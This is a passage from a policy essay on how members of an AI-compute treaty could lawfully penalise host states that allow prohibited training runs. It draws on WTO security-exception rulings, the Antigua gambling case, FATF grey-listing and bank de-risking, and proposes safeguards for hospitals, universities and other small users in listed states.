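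Russia won because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as an armed conflict and the restrictions were plausibly connected with the conflict. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but not that the emergency explained why Saudi Arabia had failed to prosecute a pirate television broadcaster.

The panel in the Russian case also examined how governments had drafted the exception in 1947. A Dutch delegate worried that it might be "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". The American delegate replied that the exception must not be so broad that "countries will put on measures which really have a commercial purpose". The delegate also said that other countries could still seek redress, which is awkward for the present American position.

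The United States lost when it used the exception to defend its tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. In a report published by the WTO (2022), a panel found that the tariffs exceeded American ceilings and that exemptions for countries such as Australia and South Korea violated equal treatment. It did not accept that the United States had acted in an emergency. 小林, in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, explains that the panel required a situation at least comparable to war in gravity.

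That panel ruled on China's complaint, and the same three experts reached the same conclusion in the cases brought by Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Shortly afterwards, another panel considered an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". In *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, the panel found that the United States had not shown that the situation in Hong Kong was an emergency.

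The United States rejected the steel rulings, saying it had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review national security (USTR 2022). If other governments accepted this position, treaty members could defend any penalty by calling it a security measure. But a host could defend its retaliation the same way, and any country could use the same defense to protect an ordinary industry.

### Is a prohibited training run an emergency?

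Treaty members would have the best case for using the exception if they detected a large training run in a hostile state that refused to admit inspectors, especially if its army wanted the model for weapons or cyberattacks. Military interests would then be at stake and tension would be high. Members could cite the American delegate who, in 1947, wanted the exception to cover precautions such as the strict trade controls the United States had imposed in the two years before it entered the Second World War.

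However, a war was already under way in Europe then. A danger that may arise years from now is much harder to describe as an emergency, even if it threatens everyone. The measure must also be taken during the emergency, so a permanent list of states with weak AI laws would probably not qualify. Treaty members would also look unconvincing if they declared an emergency while still buying the host's oil and renting its data centres.

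The clause on military supplies may be more useful for chips. It covers goods supplied to a military "directly or indirectly", which could include chips for a data centre that trains models for the host's army. It would not obviously cover chips that a private company wants to use to design drugs.

A UN Security Council decision would provide the firmest legal ground for trade penalties, because the GATT does not prevent governments from carrying out their duties under the UN Charter. But any of the council's five permanent members could protect a host by vetoing the resolution.

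| Penalty | Rules it breaks | Defence under the general exceptions | Defence under the security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip exports | Ban on export restrictions, equal treatment | Good if chips under inspection are exempt | Good if the chips supply an army, otherwise only in an emergency |
| Bar on AI services | Equal treatment if the services are "like", and any promise to open the market | Good if a lawful seller can prove its case | Mainly in an emergency |
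| General tariff | Equal treatment, often the tariff ceiling | Very poor | Only in an emergency |

The tariff is the worst choice of the three in ordinary times, but in a real emergency even it might survive a legal challenge, because the Russian case set a low standard for how closely a measure must be linked to the threat.

### What a host gains by winning

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, won a World Trade Organization case against the United States. It had built an online gambling industry with many American customers, but American law banned remote betting. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the United States had promised to open its market to gambling when it listed "other recreational services" without excluding gambling, and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero.

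The Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals, but the defence failed because a law on horse racing appeared to let American companies take some of the same bets remotely. An AI treaty member's defence would have the same weakness if the member let its own companies carry out prohibited training runs.

The United States did not change its law to comply, so Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In December 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, 0.6 percent of the request. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead. More than a decade later, Antigua was still asking the United States for a settlement.

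A host's chances are worse now because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The United States has blocked appointments to it for years. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the case then stops. The United States did this with the steel rulings, and *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* describes those cases as on hold indefinitely. The United States did it again in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

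On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again. The United States argued in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that the court had invented obligations that Congress never approved. Talks on reform continue, but with little prospect of agreement so far, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

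Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The European Union, China and Japan take part, and Malaysia joined in 2025, but the United States has stayed out. Malaysia could therefore get a binding ruling against a European ban on its AI services, but probably not against an American ban on chip sales.

Dispute settlement is slow even when it works. Panama's case took almost 34 months from the creation of the panel to the final ruling. A losing government normally has to change its measure but does not have to pay for past harm. Treaty members could therefore use an unlawful penalty to stop a three-month training run, then withdraw the penalty long before they lost the case. They would still have reasons to stay within the law, because a large host could retaliate without waiting for a ruling, and governments that value the trade rules might refuse to join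 the campaign.

### States outside the WTO and the rule against intervention

A few states, including Iran, North Korea and the Marshall Islands, do not belong to the WTO and cannot use its rules or panels. They may have rights under other trade or investment treaties, and so may foreign owners of data centres in those states. Taiwan, by contrast, is a WTO member in its own right, so it could complain about a penalty even if it were unable to join the AI treaty.

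Any state can also invoke the general rule against intervention, which forbids states to coerce each other over matters that each may decide for itself. A host would argue that its AI laws are such a matter. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice did not regard American economic pressure on Nicaragua as a breach of this rule, even though it included an end to aid, a 90 percent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota and a trade embargo. The court found, however, that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Treaty members should therefore check what they have promised a host before they cut off its trade.

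### Drafting choices that lower the risk

Treaty members should base their criteria on conduct, such as allowing unlicensed training runs above the limit, and apply them to allies and to themselves. They should accept a law that works differently but is equally effective, much as the Montreal Protocol accepts non-members that meet its limits. A company in a listed state should be able to keep selling if inspectors can confirm that it broke no rule. This would avoid the mistake the United States made when it barred turtle-safe shrimp because of the country they came from.

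The treaty should require members to offer every likely host talks on the same terms and to keep a record of the offers. Each host should have the same time to adapt. If members detect a training run in progress, they may have to act before the talks finish, but they should limit the penalty to chips and AI services and set an early expiry date.

Before listing a state, members should show it the evidence and hear its reply. They should publish their reasons and allow an appeal to people who took no part in the decision. They should also review each penalty at least once a year, because a penalty that was necessary during a training run may be arbitrary after the host state has closed the site.

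Members also need to settle any conflict between the AI treaty and WTO rules. A clause could read: "No party shall bring a WTO complaint about a measure that this agreement requires." Disputes would go to the treaty's own arbitrators. Without such a clause, a member that lost a vote on penalties could challenge them at the WTO. The clause should still bind a state that leaves the treaty, at least for penalties for what it did as a member.

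That clause could not bind a host that never joined. To penalize such a host, treaty members could ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 the WTO granted one to countries that had agreed to trade rough diamonds only with each other, to keep stones that finance rebel armies off the market. It has renewed that waiver since. WTO rules allow three-quarters of members to approve a waiver, which would take more than 120 votes, but in practice members decide by consensus, so a host or its patron could block one.

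## Limiting harm to poor countries and answering the charge of illegitimacy

A lawful penalty can still fail if other governments think it unfair and stop enforcing it. FATF and the EU have long faced complaints that their lists are unfair to small and poor countries. Banks have also reacted to the lists, and to money laundering rules generally, by dropping customers who did nothing wrong. An AI list would face both problems, and most remedies would weaken the pressure on host states.

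### The case against the lists

A finance minister from a small African country could complain that rich countries wrote the rules, and that the membership list FATF (2026) publishes includes only one African state, South Africa. The rules require inspectors, databases and trained prosecutors, which a poor government cannot afford. When it falls short, FATF puts it on a public list and foreign banks charge its citizens more. Meanwhile, the EU leaves its own members off its lists, and the United States lets almost all its companies hide their owners. The minister could conclude that the lists punish states for being poor and weak, even though more dirty money passes through New York and London.

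Much of this is true. Fracassi and colleagues found that richer countries score better in FATF's reviews. If their estimate holds over a wide range of incomes, a country with $40,000 of income per person would score 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than one with $2,500, a difference of about one grade on FATF's four-grade scale. Each doubling of population is associated with a further 0.05 to 0.15 points, perhaps because even a country with few banks needs a supervisor and a financial intelligence unit. These are correlations, so something else that rich countries share could explain part of the gap.

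*The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (Maslen, 2023) gives examples of the cost. South Africa budgeted 14 billion rand, about $740 million, to support its agencies that fight financial crime. Senegal struggled to complete its action plan partly because it lacked the experts and money to train staff at financial businesses.

The make-up of the grey list supports the minister less than it once did. In mid-October 2023, 11 of the 26 listed jurisdictions were in sub-Saharan Africa. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025) reports that Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left the list in October 2025, which cut the region's share to seven of 20. A year later it was four of 18. But only two of those 18, Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands, are high-income, and none is a member of FATF in its own right.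 Members can be grey-listed too, as Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have been.

### Europe and the United States

The EU defends leaving its members off its lists by saying that they already face stronger controls. They must apply EU directives, and the Commission can take them to court. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld an order for Ireland to recover €13 billion in tax from Apple.

That answers the charge that EU members face no consequences, but not the charge that the EU uses a different test for outsiders. In 2019 the European Parliament said that seven EU countries, including Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, showed traits of a tax haven. The EU could answer the second charge by publishing an assessment of each member against the criteria it applies to non-members.

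The American case is harder to defend. From January 2024 many companies had to report their real owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office. That year FATF raised the US rating for company ownership rules from the lowest grade to the second highest (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners from this requirement.

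In *Corporate Transparency* (2026), GAO, the US government's auditor, urged the Treasury to address the resulting gaps. Instead, FinCEN made the exemptions permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. In U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as a way to spare small businesses a burden without compromising national security.

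FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF gave the country the lowest rating for effectiveness on company ownership, the same as in 2016. An estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year now have to report their owners, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule would have covered. FATF asked the United States to remove the exemption for Americans and gave it three years to carry out the main recommendations. It placed the country under enhanced follow-up but did not grey-list it.

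The listing criteria can explain this without favouritism. The United States had ten poor ratings on the recommendations, fewer than the 15 that trigger the listing process, and weak results on only two outcomes. But these tests are based on the number of gaps, not on how much money could pass through each one. The United States therefore passes even though no federal register records who owns most of its companies, while a small state with 15 moderate gaps and a few hundred shell companies fails.

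An AI list should therefore weigh each gap by the amount of compute it leaves unsupervised. The United States has most of the world's advanced AI clusters, so it would be among the first states reviewed. Reviewing it early could start a quarrel that drives away the government with the most control over chip supplies. The American ownership rules also matter directly, because a developer could rent chips through an American shell company and hide who was behind it.

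### How FATF answers

FATF replies that grey-listing is not a sanction, because FATF asks for no extra checks and warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. In 2024 it also changed its criteria to put less pressure on the poorest countries.

FATF has also given outsiders more of a voice. FATF (2026) reported that Jamaica and Nigeria took part in its June meeting as guests in their own right. The chairs of the regional bodies now advise FATF through a new Global Strategy Group, and an alliance of financial regulators from 83 developing economies has become an observer. These changes let poorer countries argue their case earlier, but FATF's members still make the decisions, by consensus.

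Weak controls also hurt poor countries, because they make it easier for corrupt officials to move public money abroad. This gives poor countries a good reason to want strong rules, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the decisions.

### From a listing to a closed bank account

A bank may still have a sound business reason to leave a listed country. A listing can lead to a closed account in six steps:

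1. National regulators pass the list on. In June 2026 the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to consider the listed countries' risks.
2. A bank in New York or London raises the country's risk rating, so its staff have more payments to check.
3. The bank handles foreign payments for a local bank in the listed country, as its correspondent. It asks the local bank for more information about its customers.
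4. The correspondent compares its costs with its income. Suppose the account earns $50,000 a year and ordinary checks cost $20,000. If the listing raises that cost to $60,000, the account loses $10,000 a year even before the bank considers the risk of a fine.
5. The correspondent closes the account. The local bank has to find another correspondent or pay a bank that still has one.
6. To keep its remaining correspondents, the local bank closes the accounts of customers that worry them, such as charities and money transfer companies.

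A bank customer flagged as suspicious may never find out why. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) explains that laws against tipping off suspects limit what a bank can disclose. It also warns that AI systems trained on biased data may flag people from certain regions too often, and that people may be unable to challenge the result when even the bank does not understand it.

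### Somali remittances and Caribbean banks

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the responding banking authorities reported a decline, and the Caribbean appeared to be the worst-affected region.

Somalia had almost no formal banks in 2013, and its people relied on about $1.3 billion a year from relatives abroad. That year Barclays decided to close the accounts of many British money transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia. A few months earlier, HSBC had agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures to control money laundering, and Barclays wanted to reduce its own risk. Dahabshiil won a court order that kept its account open for a time, and the two companies settled in 2014.

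In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, also stopped serving the companies that sent it. Remittances did not collapse. Some companies found smaller banks, and others carried cash to Dubai, which was more expensive and harder for the police to trace.

In Belize, most banks lost important correspondent banks in 2015 and 2016. By mid-2016 only two of the country's nine domestic and international banks still had full correspondent services, according to the IMF. Businesses found it harder to pay for imports, and some banks had to send payments through more expensive intermediaries.

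Neither Somalia nor Belize was on FATF's grey list at the time, although the Caribbean regional body had publicly criticised Belize in 2013. Listing therefore cannot be the main explanation for either case. The best evidence that listing itself has an effect is the fall in payments to listed countries described earlier.

Low profits explain much of the rest, since a small country sends too few payments to cover the fixed cost of an account. But low profits are hard to separate from money laundering rules. The account in the example made $30,000 a year before the checks became more expensive, and a large bank might have kept it at that profit. Even if FATF abolished its lists, banks would still pay for checks and fear fines, so many small customers would remain unprofitable.

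### What FATF changed, and whether it helped

In February 2025 FATF revised Recommendation 1, its standard on matching controls to risk. Countries should now apply "proportionate" measures, and should allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. For example, a bank could let a farmer without a passport or a utility bill open an account with a low spending limit. FATF published new guidance on financial inclusion that June.

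Recommendation 6 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and groups linked to terrorism. In June 2026, FATF revised it so that sanctions do not block the money and goods needed for humanitarian aid and basic needs. A charity may have to pay fees or taxes to such a group to bring food into an area the group controls, and before the revision, a bank that handled the payment could break the law. The revision brings the recommendation into line with exemptions that the UN Security Council had already adopted.

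No published study yet shows that these revisions have kept accounts open or sped up aid. The second revision is only months old, and national governments still have to change their own rules. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, reports that participants at an industry summit in October 2026 still complained that legal uncertainty leads to de-risking.

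Allowing banks to make simpler checks may well have only a modest effect. FATF has warned against wholesale de-risking since 2014, but banks went on closing accounts. Simpler checks reduce a bank's costs, but the bank may still fear that a regulator will fine it if a customer turns out to be a criminal.

### How an AI list could cut off innocent users

Chip sellers and cloud companies would have similar reasons to leave. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 million a year in a listed country and could be fined $500 million for helping a prohibited run. If its lawyers put the chance of an accidental violation at one percent a year, the expected fine is $5 million a year, more than twice the revenue. The company would do better to stop serving the country, and perhaps its neighbours too if it feared that customers there were fronts for buyers in the listed country.

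A hospital could then lose the software that reads its scans, a university could lose its research computing, and a start-up could lose the servers behind its translation app. None of them needs anything close to 10^24 operations. They would also have fewer alternatives than bank customers do, because there are few suppliers. However, having few suppliers makes it easier for treaty members to give them clear instructions.

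### Safeguards and what each one costs

**Members could exempt small users** by letting anyone in a listed state rent up to 28,000 chip-hours a year, enough to run three H100s all year at a cost of about $66,000. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours at a realistic speed, so an evader would need 25 exempt accounts for a run that size and 2,500 for a run of 10^26. The exemption would therefore barely weaken the pressure against large runs, but someone with 25 shell companies could exploit it for a run of 10^24. The shared customer records proposed earlier would reduce that risk.

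FATF's experience suggests that an exemption alone would not keep suppliers in the country. Members should also promise not to fine a supplier that made the required checks and reported anything suspicious, even if a customer deceived it. The promise would make some suppliers less careful, so it should not cover suppliers that ignored obvious warning signs.

**Paid technical help.** At the earlier estimate of $2 million each, regulators for 20 poor countries would cost about $40 million a year. This help would weaken pressure mainly by delaying listings. If members postponed a listing for a year while they trained inspectors, a host with enough chips could complete four 90-day runs. Members should therefore allow extra time only for fixing weak laws, never for a run they have detected. They should also help states that already comply, or a government could earn money by threatening to become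 a haven.

**Shared compute under supervision.** Members could use shared compute, which earlier sections described as a reward for joining the treaty, to protect hospitals and universities in a listed state as well. Sixty H100s in a member's data centre would cost about $1.2 million a year at market rates. As with India's uranium, access to these chips could free local ones for a prohibited run. Sixty freed chips would be slightly too few to complete 10^24 operations in a year, but a host could combine them with others. Members should give priority to institutions that own no chips, and inspect the chips of those that do.

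**Seats for small states.** Suppose the body that decides on listings has 15 members, five of them from small or poor states, and needs ten votes to list a country. Six members could block a listing, so the five would need one ally. If the body required consensus, any one of them could protect a host. A state should not vote on its own case, and members should not share secret evidence with a government that might warn the host. The seats would still slow some decisions, but poor countries would have more reason to enforce rules they had helped to write.

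A listed state needs a way to appeal, and so does a customer that a supplier has cut off. If the penalty were suspended during a 60-day appeal, a host state could finish two-thirds of a 90-day training run before the ruling. The penalty on the state should therefore stay in force during the appeal, but small users should keep their access until judges rule on their cases. Those rulings could come within two weeks, because the main evidence would be a bill and the owner's identity.

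An appeal also requires members to explain their decision, which could reveal how they detect hidden runs. Members could show the full evidence to independent judges and a security-cleared lawyer for the state, and give the public a summary. Even then, some intelligence agencies would refuse to share evidence, and members would have to drop some listings that were probably correct.
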